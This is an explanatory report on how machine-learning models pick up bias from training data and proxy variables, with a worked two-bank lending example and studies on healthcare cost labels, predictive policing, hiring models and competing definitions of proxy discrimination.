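# Bias from Training Data and Proxy Variables: Why It Shows in a Model's Outputs and Not in Its Code

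## Code, training data and the learned model

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people. Sometimes the cause is a rule that a person wrote. The problem is harder when a program learns its rules from records of past cases, because it can favour men over women, or one race over another, even if no programmer wrote an instruction to do so and the program never receives anyone's sex or race.

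Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability, that the law or an organisation's own policy forbids using as a basis for a decision. United States law has two main doctrines of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification.

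Organizations now use learned models in decisions about loans, jobs, medical care and public benefits. In the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 54% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI to model credit risk. Bank staff usually make the final decision, but software sometimes grants small retail loans by itself, according to the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of meetings with 13 banks. Employers use AI to parse résumés and match candidates to jobs. In a December 2025 survey by SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, 27% of the staff surveyed reported AI in recruiting. American hospitals use predictive models mostly to estimate how an inpatient's health will develop. Vendors sell similar tools to courts and social services, according to the textbook *Fairness and Machine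 Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022).

### A written rule and a learned one

The simplest way to automate a loan decision is to write the rule in code, such as "if income is at least 35,000, approve; otherwise refuse". Anyone who can read the program can read the whole policy. If the bank wanted to require a higher income from applicants in one part of town, a programmer would have to add that rule to the code, where an auditor could find it.

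Many tasks are hard to reduce to rules written by hand. Barocas and colleagues give the example of recognising objects in photographs, which people do easily but can't fully describe in rules. In machine learning, the computer instead works out a rule from many examples that have already been sorted. A bank could write a lending rule by hand, but it uses machine learning in the hope that thousands of past cases will show which details matter, and how much, more reliably than a loan officer's hunch. Their textbook also cites some support for this hope from a 2002 study, which found automated underwriting more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting.

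Each example consists of features and a label. The features are the information about a case, such as the applicant's income. The label is the recorded outcome, here whether the bank approved the loan. Training is the search for a rule that uses the features to approximate the labels.

### One program, two rules

Two hypothetical banks operate in the same town, which has a western and an eastern district. Each bank provides a file of eight past decisions with two features, income and district. The applicants in one file match those in the other.

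| Income | Bank A, West | Bank A, East | Bank B, West | Bank B, East |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| 30,000 | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| 40,000 | approved | approved | approved | **refused** |
| 50,000 | approved | approved | approved | approved |

The files differ in one decision out of eight. Bank B turned down the eastern applicant on 40,000.

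Both banks run the same training program. In Python, a common programming language, it takes eleven lines:

```
def train(records):
    b = w1 = w2 = 0.0
    for _ in range(5000):
        db = d1 = d2 = 0.0
        for x1, x2, label in records:
            error = label - (b + w1*x1 + w2*x2)
            db += error
            d1 += error * x1
            d2 += error * x2
        b, w1, w2 = b + 0.01*db, w1 + 0.01*d1, w2 + 0.01*d2
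    return b, w1, w2
```

Here x1 is income in tens of thousands, x2 is 1 for the East and 0 for the West, and the label is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The program first sets a base, b, and the feature weights, w1 and w2, to zero. It computes a score for every applicant, b + w1·x1 + w2·x2, and subtracts the score from the label to get an error. Then it adjusts b, w1 and w2 a little in the direction that shrinks the errors. It runs these steps 5,000 times, starting each time from the adjusted values.

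On Bank B's file, the first round leaves the base at 0.03, the income weight at 0.14 and the district weight at 0.01. The eastern applicant on 40,000 then scores 0.60, against a label of 0. The two poorer eastern applicants also score too high, and the richest scores too low by a smaller amount. The eastern scores add up to more than the labels, so the second round lowers the district weight to just below zero. Training ends with the district weight at −0.25, when no change to any of the three numbers would reduce the sum of the squared errors.

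The finished rules are these, with approval for any score of 0.5 or more:

- Trained on Bank A's file: score = −0.90 + 0.40 × income + 0 × district
- Trained on Bank B's file: score = −0.725 + 0.35 × income − 0.25 × district

Each rule reproduces all eight decisions in its own file. Bank A's rule, like the hand-written line above, approves anyone with an income of at least 35,000, wherever they live. Bank B's rule does the same in the West, but in the East it requires about 42,100, a threshold that nobody typed. That threshold also applies to applicants who don't exactly match anyone in the records. An applicant with an income of 38,000, which appears in neither file, gets a loan from Bank A in either district but from Bank B only in the West.

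Suppose that the two districts are the same size, that a racial minority makes up four in five people in the East and one in five in the West, and that applicants' incomes are spread evenly over the four levels in the table, whatever their race. Bank A's rule then approves half of each group. Bank B's approves 45% of the majority and 30% of the minority, because district serves as a proxy, or stand-in, for race. Race is in neither file, and the code refers to income and district only as x1 and x2.

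### What is code, what is data and what is model

The source code is what the programmers wrote, and for a learning system it is mainly the procedure for learning. The training data are the records the procedure runs on. The weights are the numbers the procedure produces, and the model is the decision rule those numbers define. Once training ends, the bank can delete both the eleven lines of code and the eight records, and the model will keep making the same decisions, because it needs only the three weights and a line of arithmetic to apply them.

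(There is some hand-written code on that side as well. Somebody chose the cutoff of 0.5, and somebody chose which two features to record. Those choices can matter a good deal, but they were identical at the two banks, so they can't explain why the rules differ.)

Real models have the same parts on a larger scale. According to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the 13 European banks mostly use models built from decision trees for credit scoring. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, and training picks the questions and the thresholds. A large language model, such as one behind a chatbot, has billions of weights and is trained mostly on text. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning once it is in use, so the rule somebody tests is the same rule that will make decisions until the model is next trained.

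Training does not determine why a pattern exists. Bank B's officer may have distrusted people from the East, or the applicant may have defaulted on an earlier loan that the officer knew about but the file omits. Either way, the label is 0 and the program produces the same −0.25. Barocas and colleagues describe a hypothetical hiring model that predicts job performance from college grades and an interview score. The model never receives the applicants' group, but it still selects one group more often because that group's past performance ratings were higher. The ratings alone can't show whether the gap came from prejudiced managers, an unwelcoming workplace, unequal schooling before anyone applied, or some real difference between the groups.

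The same book makes the broader point that a learning procedure has no general way to tell knowledge from stereotypes. Both are regularities in the data, and the difference lies in social norms and moral judgement. For example, the link between smoking and cancer is knowledge that a hospital wants its model to learn, while the idea that girls like pink and boys like blue is a stereotype.

### Bias and unfairness

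The word "bias" is confusing because people use it both for the fact that decisions shift systematically with some attribute and for the judgment that the shift is wrong. Bank B's rule takes 0.25 off the score of everyone in the East, which is bias in the first sense whether or not anyone objects.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on hiring, loan and admissions decisions. They use "bias" in the factual sense, to mean any systematic shift caused by the presence or absence of an attribute, and say that whether a bias is inappropriate depends on the context. For example, one model picked candidates with better Spanish for interview 4 percentage points more often. Better Spanish looks like an ordinary qualification for a job dealing with Spanish-speaking customers, but favoring it is odd for a job where nobody speaks Spanish, and might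 work for or against people of a particular ethnic background.

Barocas and colleagues describe a 2016 investigation into the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery, which the company chose with a data-driven system. In many American cities, the share of White residents whose homes qualified for the service was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon answered that the system was based on efficiency and cost and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders don't know how far the system used machine learning, but a learned model could plausibly have produced the same map. People could object to the result without disputing Amazon's account, because their objection drew on the history of racial segregation in American cities and the worry that the service would add to it. Barocas and colleagues remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system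 had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit, though the shift in decisions would have been just as systematic.

From here on, this report uses "bias" only in the factual sense, and "unfair" or "discriminatory" for the judgement. Statisticians also call an estimate biased if it is wrong on average in one direction, such as predicted delivery times that are always a few hours too early, even if no social groups are involved. Separating the fact from the judgement matters because they require different evidence. Measurement can establish that Bank B approves 30% of one group and 45% of another, but not that the bank lacks a good reason for the difference.

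### Where the bias is, and who could find it

If no line of code and no input mentions race, where is the bias, and who could find it?

In the toy example, the bias entered through one refusal in Bank B's file, and after training it is in one weight. A programmer who reviews the code won't find it, because Bank A runs the same code without the bias. A compliance officer who checks the list of inputs will see income and district, and may well approve both. Someone who reads the weights will notice the −0.25, but to see that it affects the races differently, they would also need a fact about the town that is in neither the file nor the model. Someone with access only to the bank's application form could submit the same application twice, once from each district, and compare the answers.

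Most of this gets harder as the system grows. An odd refusal that stands out among eight decisions is hard to spot among a million with a hundred features each. Nobody can read a billion weights the way they can read three. Even a model's owners may not understand it well. Singh and colleagues report that a few of the 13 banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reach results.

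About two-thirds of the financial firms surveyed by Garvey and colleagues do not monitor their AI for bias or discrimination. The firms chose to take part and reported on their own practices. Those most engaged with AI were probably the most likely to respond, so the industry-wide share could be higher.

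## How bias in training data reaches the model

In the example of the two banks, bias reached the model through one refused application. Records can also carry bias in other ways, sometimes when every entry is accurate. Barocas and Selbst (2016) give an influential classification in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article about how models can discriminate without anyone intending it. The article covers what can go wrong at each step of building a model.

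*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, summarises how bias enters a hiring model. An employer that wants "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable, and some definitions favour one group over another. It then needs examples, which may record prejudiced decisions or include too few people from some groups. The features it collects may be too coarse to tell strong candidates from weak ones in some groups, a problem that Barocas and Selbst call granularity. A feature can predict performance well and still be a proxy for group membership. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. It dropped the feature because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated.

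Barocas and Selbst also describe masking, in which an employer deliberately picks proxies to hide an intention to discriminate. They consider it the lesser worry because job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from paying to hide it this way.

### Past decisions as labels

A model trained on hiring decisions learns to predict whom recruiters chose, not who would have done the job well. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. Most of these graduates are labeled as rejected in the training data, so the model learns to score them lower, as happened with Bank B's eastern district. Performance ratings can bias a model in the same way, for example if managers gave disabled employees lower ratings for equal work.

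### A substitute outcome: cost in place of illness

Accurate labels can also introduce bias when they record something other than what the organisation cares about. The best-documented case is from American health care, where large health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most.

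Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product of this kind at a large academic hospital. They had access to the inputs, scores, label and patients' later medical records, which is rare for outside researchers. Their main sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015.

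The software takes a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, and gives each patient a risk score for the next year. The maker excluded race from the inputs. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

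The cause was the label. The maker had trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a substitute for how ill the patient would be. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including the difficulty of reaching a clinic or leaving work, distrust of the medical system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately in these conditions will understate how ill Black patients are.

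To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same training method, left out race, and differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
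| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. But the selected patients then accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme exists mainly to save money.

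(The study's abstract has a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is not the effect of a new label. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill.)

Doctors corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the system's maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost and left the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

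The same training procedure gave a very different result with a different label, so the procedure was not at fault. Somewhere a line of code or a settings file must have named cost as the column to predict. But a reviewer who found that line would have learned only that the product predicted cost, which was standard in the industry. The choice was harmful because less money is spent on Black patients at the same level of illness, and the program contained no record of that disparity.

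Obermeyer and colleagues later advised developers, in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, to focus on the variable a model predicts and not on the variables it uses to predict it (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). This advice is a little too strong. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returns to the same case and finds that, if cost is the only label available, leaving out some features can make the model both more accurate and more equitable. A feature that mostly reflects how readily someone uses medical care will improve a prediction of cost but can worsen a prediction of illness.

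Including race as an input doesn't correct a flawed label. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, body mass index and race to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Compared with a label that also counts blood tests, the model's scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who seldom see a doctor are more likely to have undiagnosed diabetes.

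### Too few examples, or less informative ones

Training reduces the total error over everyone in the training data, so a pattern that holds for most people outweighs one that holds for a few. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 90 of them young. Among the young employees, the good performers are the ones with a professional certificate. Among the ten older employees, the good performers learned on the job and have no certificate. The rule "choose people with a certificate" is right about all 90 younger employees but misses every good older one. Barocas and Selbst describe a similar case and point out that an employer's own past discrimination can be why its files contain so few people from a group.

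The harm depends on the groups differing in this way. If a certificate predicted good performance at every age, a model trained only on young people would also work for older people.

Even with plenty of examples, the features can be less informative about one group than about another. Barocas and Selbst give the example of employers who put a lot of weight on the reputation of an applicant's college, which may have little to do with skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious colleges less often, so reputation doesn't help employers distinguish the skilled members of those groups from the unskilled. Employers get the name of a college for free, but they would have to pay to collect the more detailed information that would distinguish them.

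A related problem is that medical records partly reflect how much health care a patient uses. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a study of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were statistically significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, and the checklist treats them as signs that a patient uses a lot of health care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has a nearly empty record, which can look just like a healthy person's.

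### Feedback

Some models help produce the data used to train their successors. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its next set of training data can't show that the refusal was a mistake. The effect can be stronger in policing, because officers record more crime where they spend more time.

The classic demonstration is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), a study of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate where drug crime happened, and not only where police recorded it, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey on drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But the police had made most of their drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

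Lum and Isaac then ran these records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of crime-prediction software. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes to forecast the next day's hotspots. In a simulation of 2011, it targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

In that first run, extra patrols did not affect the records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places and those for the rest of the city kept growing.

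The study is strong evidence that the loop can occur, but weaker evidence about what PredPol did in practice. The 20% was an assumption. The estimates of where drug crime happens also depend on people using drugs near home, as Lum notes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). PredPol told Mic that it didn't forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021), which later investigated the company, pointed out that the Oakland study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions. The loop should be weaker for crimes that victims usually report themselves, because those records depend less on where the police patrol, though willingness to call the police also varies between neighbourhoods.

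### Which kinds of bias do the most harm

The cases so far come from different fields, so they can't show which route matters most. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compared three kinds of data bias in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) by adding controlled amounts of each to the same datasets. They used five datasets of ordinary records and two of medical images, and withheld the protected attribute from the models.

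To create under-representation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They left the test data unchanged.

Their main measure is the gap between groups in how often the model correctly labels people who deserve a favourable label, such as borrowers who are in fact good risks. It is the share labelled correctly in the advantaged group minus the share in the disadvantaged group, so a gap of 0.10 means the share is 10 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group. The last column of the table gives the strength of the proxies, measured by how well a second model can predict the protected attribute from the other features, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

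| Prediction and groups compared | Gap, original data | Gap, whole group deleted | Gap, 20% of labels changed | Gap, all labels changed | Proxy strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rate, by race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
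| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Deleting members of the disadvantaged group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two rows, income by sex and chest X-rays. For income by sex, the gap was still only 0.09 after the researchers had deleted 80% of the women. Deletion probably had so little effect because the features and the outcome were related in much the same way in both groups, so the model could learn about one group from the other.

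Label bias was much worse, especially where proxies were strong. If the features reveal who belongs to the disadvantaged group, the model can learn to give lower scores to that group alone. With weak proxies, it can't separate the groups as well, and the false labels lower its predictions for both. This happened in the employment data, where the gap stayed small partly because the model also recognised fewer people in the advantaged group. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time from the data on income by sex, the false labels had less and less effect on the gap.

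The researchers also combined label bias with under-representation. With 20% of the labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of the eight rows when they left the disadvantaged group out of training. They conclude that adding more people from a group can do harm if their labels are biased. The evidence for this is thin because most of the six differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Only the difference for marital status was clearly larger, and in that row the gap had shrunk even with correct labels.

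The experiments treat the original labels as correct, although police and court records have biases of their own, and they don't cover badly measured features or feedback. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing, because testing on data with the same false labels as the training data will hide the problem.

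These experiments led to a "data bias profile", a short numerical description of a dataset. It records how much the groups differ in size, how much better a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in the advantaged group, and how strong the proxies are. The profile is a prototype and has no thresholds for how much bias is too much.

### "Bias in, bias out"

The common summary "bias in, bias out" fits Bank B well enough, but it doesn't always hold. The hospital software turned accurate cost data into scores that understated Black patients' illness. A model can also learn from biased decisions and end up less biased than the people who made them.

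Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, works out when this happens. In his theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. Type 1 candidates are more likely to pass, but the recruiter prefers Type 0. Occasionally, something irrelevant, such as the weather or a sports result, leads the recruiter to choose Type 1 anyway. Cowgill calls these random influences noise.

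Let q be how often the recruiter picks Type 1, and let p1 and p0 be the chances that Type 1 and Type 0 candidates pass an interview. The firm's records show only who received an offer, so candidates the recruiter passed over have the same label as candidates who failed the interview. A model trained on these records predicts an offer with probability q × p1 for Type 1 and (1 − q) × p0 for Type 0. The firm then always interviews the type with the higher prediction.

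Suppose that Type 1 candidates pass 60% of the time and Type 0 candidates 30%.

| Recruiter picks Type 1 | Prediction for Type 1 | Prediction for Type 0 | Model picks Type 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| never | 0 | 0.30 | never |
| 20% of the time | 0.12 | 0.24 | never |
| 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 | always |

If the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the model copies the recruiter's choices exactly. If the recruiter picks Type 1 candidates, who are the better ones, 20% of the time, the model does worse than the recruiter because it never picks them. At 40%, enough of the Type 1 candidates the recruiter picked have succeeded to outweigh the recruiter's prejudice, and the model picks Type 1 every time.

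The turning point is where q equals p0 / (p0 + p1), which is one third in this example. It would be one tenth if Type 1 candidates passed 90% of the time and Type 0 candidates 10%. So a large injustice can be easier to correct than a small one, provided the recruiter sometimes departs from it. But even in the last row of the table, the model's predictions understate how much better Type 1 is. They differ by a third, although Type 1 candidates are actually twice as likely to pass. Cowgill shows that this distortion disappears completely only if the recruiter chose at random.

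All of this assumes that the interviews are fair. If interviewers also mark Type 1 candidates down, noise in the recruiter's choices may not be enough to lead the model to prefer Type 1. In the example, no amount of noise is enough once interviewers give Type 1 successes less than half the credit they deserve.

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several years of applications, with a job offer as the label. In the experiment, the model overrode the human screeners' choices for a random set of applicants. Candidates picked only by the model were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those picked by both the model and the screeners. The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges. This is good evidence that a model can improve on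 the people it learned from, although it comes from one job at one site. Cowgill says that bias about race or gender may sometimes be too consistent for a model to learn to correct it.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) found that at another firm, a model trained in the ordinary way on past records was better than the firm's recruiters at picking applicants who would get the job. But it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interview. Li told MIT Sloan that the model would virtually eliminate these applicants.

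The same researchers also built a model that explores, giving extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain because the records contain few people like them. Their slides for an NBER conference report that Black and Hispanic applicants made up 10% of those the recruiters interviewed and 23% of those this model selected. The share of interviews that led to a hire rose from 10% to 25%, although the model was not designed to favor diversity for its own sake. In effect, the model deliberately gives applicants the kind of chance that Cowgill's recruiters gave by accident. His theory suggests one possible reason that ordinary training did so badly at this firm. Its recruiters may have taken too few chances on Black and Hispanic applicants for the records to show how well they would do. Comparing the two studies can't settle this, because they also differ in the employer and the training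 method.

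## What makes a feature a proxy

In the town with the two banks, someone who knows a person's district can guess that person's race correctly four times out of five. This is true of both banks' customers, but only Bank B's model uses district. Whether district is a proxy for race at Bank A depends on how "proxy" is defined.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of competing definitions, distinguishes two meanings that people often confuse. "Postcode is a proxy for race" describes an association, which would exist even if nobody had built a model. "The model uses postcode as a proxy for race" describes something the model does. District is a proxy at both banks if an association is enough, but only at Bank B if the model must also use it.

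### The elements of a proxy

Tschantz breaks the definitions of a proxy into seven elements. The most basic is capacity, meaning how well the feature can recreate the protected attribute. Capacity comes in degrees and depends on which population you measure. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with the attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a hiring tool is sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta, it isn't obvious which correlation matters.

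Proxy use means that the feature helps determine the model's prediction, and the two banks differ in this. Another element is that the model does not use the protected attribute itself. Neither bank's model uses it, but if a model received race and also used district because it tracks race, many people would still call district a proxy. A further element is impact on outcomes, meaning that the decisions end up associated with the attribute, as they do at Bank B but not at Bank A.

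All of this can be true of a model by coincidence. A lender's model might use postcode in a way that hardly affects anyone, while a different feature produces the racial gap in approvals. The remaining three elements, which Tschantz calls second-order relations, therefore concern whether one of these facts causes another.

The use of a proxy is consequential if it causes the gap in outcomes. We can test this at Bank B by assigning every applicant to the same district. The gap then disappears, with the bank approving 50% of each group if everyone is assigned to the West and 25% of each if everyone is assigned to the East.

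A feature substitutes for the attribute if the model uses it because the attribute is unavailable. Its use is capacity-induced if the model uses it because it tracks the attribute. Usually both are true, but one can be true without the other. Suppose an insurer can predict claims well enough from either a customer's sex or an expensive check of driving records, and that driving records are unrelated to sex. If the law forbids the insurer to use sex, it will pay for the records, which then replace sex without revealing it. Conversely, some training methods use every feature that correlates at all with the label. Such a method might use a feature only because it tracks sex, but would still use it if sex were available.

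Tschantz finds no set of these elements that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The case for using the term is stronger when more of the elements hold and when they hold more strongly, but other researchers have wanted a more definite criterion.

### A part of the computation

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) treat a model as a program that can be split into a part that computes an intermediate result and the rest, which takes that result as an input. They say the model has proxy use of a protected attribute if it contains a part whose result is strongly associated with the attribute, and changing that result while leaving the other inputs alone can change the model's output.

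A proxy and the attribute it stands for must each predict the other. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women, where a person's room and sex predict each other. A locker number also predicts sex, but sex doesn't predict the locker number, so the number by itself is not a proxy. A model that used the number to work out the room would contain a proxy. Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions because enough inputs together can predict almost any attribute, so a one-way test would flag most learned models.

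Perfect proxies are rare, so there is also a version with thresholds. It measures the association between a part's result X and an attribute Z as

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(X,Z) is the total uncertainty about both. The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that a person's decision would change if the part's result came from another person picked at random.

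At Bank B, if the two races are equally common, the association between district and race is only 0.16, even though predicting race from district is right four times in five. The influence is 0.125, because district affects the decision only for the quarter of applicants with incomes of 40,000, and a random swap changes their district half the time. Whoever applies the definition chooses the thresholds. Bank B's model has proxy use of race if both are set at 0.1, but not if both are set at 0.2.

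Proxy use is also not yet proxy discrimination. For that, Datta and colleagues require a person to judge that the particular use is inappropriate.

### An intervention on the proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of what causes what. Race may affect where people live, which may affect their savings, which affect a credit score. In this framework a proxy is a variable downstream of the protected attribute that somebody chooses to label as one, because they think it should not affect the prediction. A prediction R shows no proxy discrimination based on the proxy P if

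Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

The "do" stands for an intervention, so the formula compares what the model would predict if somebody moved everyone to the East with what it would predict if they moved everyone to the West, including any changes the move caused in other features. Without the "do", the formula would compare people who live in the East with people who live in the West, who may differ in many other ways. If moving doesn't affect incomes, Bank B would approve 25% of applicants after one move and 50% after the other, so its model fails.

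This approach is appealing partly because imagining a person with a different address or name is much easier than imagining them with a different race, which is hard even to make sense of.

Deleting the proxy from the inputs is not always enough to satisfy the definition. Suppose that living in the East reduces people's savings by 2,000 on average, and that a model adds 0.1 to the score for every 1,000 saved. The model then takes 0.2 off the score of a typical easterner without receiving the district. If it does receive the district, it can cancel the effect by adding 0.2 for everyone in the East. In general, if the model gives savings a weight of λ and the proxy changes savings by β, the proxy needs a weight of −λβ. Even then, race can affect the score by any route that doesn't pass through district, so a model that satisfies the definition for one named proxy may still be racially biased.

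Tschantz objects that a proxy need not be an effect of the attribute it stands in for. An employer that wants to avoid people with high medical costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low medical costs, but neither causes the other.

### The reason a feature is useful

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a practice that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group, and that is useful at least in part because of that disproportion. It can be intentional, as when American banks refused to serve Black neighbourhoods in order to avoid Black customers. It can also be unintentional, if the protected attribute helps to predict something the organisation legitimately wants to know.

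Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership probably predicts claims because members are more likely to come from families with these variants. If the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price also falls mostly on Black customers. But membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race, assuming that other variables explain any racial difference in life expectancy, so on this definition it is not a proxy for race.

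For Bank B, the result of the same test depends on why the loan officer turned people down, which is a fact outside the model. If the officer refused people because of their race, district predicts refusals only because it tracks race, and with enough records, adding race to the inputs would shrink the weight on district to about zero. If the officer distrusted everyone from the East, whatever their race, district would keep its weight.

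The test can also give unclear results. Tschantz points out that if two features predict the label equally well, one common training method splits the weight evenly between them. Either can then look like a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor adds second.

### Four hard cases

Datta and colleagues describe a segregated town with two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. Under their definition, a bank that lends only in the mostly white postcodes uses postcode as a proxy for race. A bank that lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black one, perhaps because both are suburbs, does not, because that grouping carries no information about race. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, both banks discriminate by proxy once someone has labelled postcode a proxy, because moving house can change either bank's decision.

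In another example from Datta and colleagues, the bank still sorts people by the racial make-up of their postcode, but hides this by evening out the approval rates. It does so by offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. This counts as proxy use because the sorting step is still in the program. But the bank passes the intervention test if moving everyone to a different postcode would leave the overall approval rate unchanged. It would fail a stricter version, also from Kilbertus and colleagues, that compares people whose other features are the same.

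Prince and Schwarcz count postcode as a proxy for race if it predicts repayment partly because it tracks race. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that their account wrongly excludes postcode, which also tracks wealth and income and so would still predict repayment in a model that included race. But this objection holds only if a proxy's usefulness must come entirely from its link to the attribute, and Prince and Schwarcz require only that it come "at least in part" from that link. If adding race to the model cut the weight on postcode by a third, postcode would qualify.

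Gaps in employment are harder to classify. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 job applicants are disabled, and that 60 of them have a gap in their work history, as do 180 of the other 900. A model that marks down gaps affects disabled applicants three times as often as others. Yet three-quarters of the people with gaps are not disabled, and the two-way association is only 0.04, so this would not count as proxy use unless the threshold were very low. That seems to be a weakness of the two-way measure, which tends to give low scores when the protected group is small. The intervention test avoids this problem. Disability can cause a gap, so one may label gaps a proxy, and the model fails if removing a gap from someone's history would change its predictions. The result of the usefulness test depends on why gaps are predictive. If they predict early resignation because employers fail to accommodate disabled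 staff, who then leave, gaps are a proxy for disability. If recruiters disliked gaps whatever the reason for them, the model learned that dislike, and the extra harm to disabled people is a side effect.

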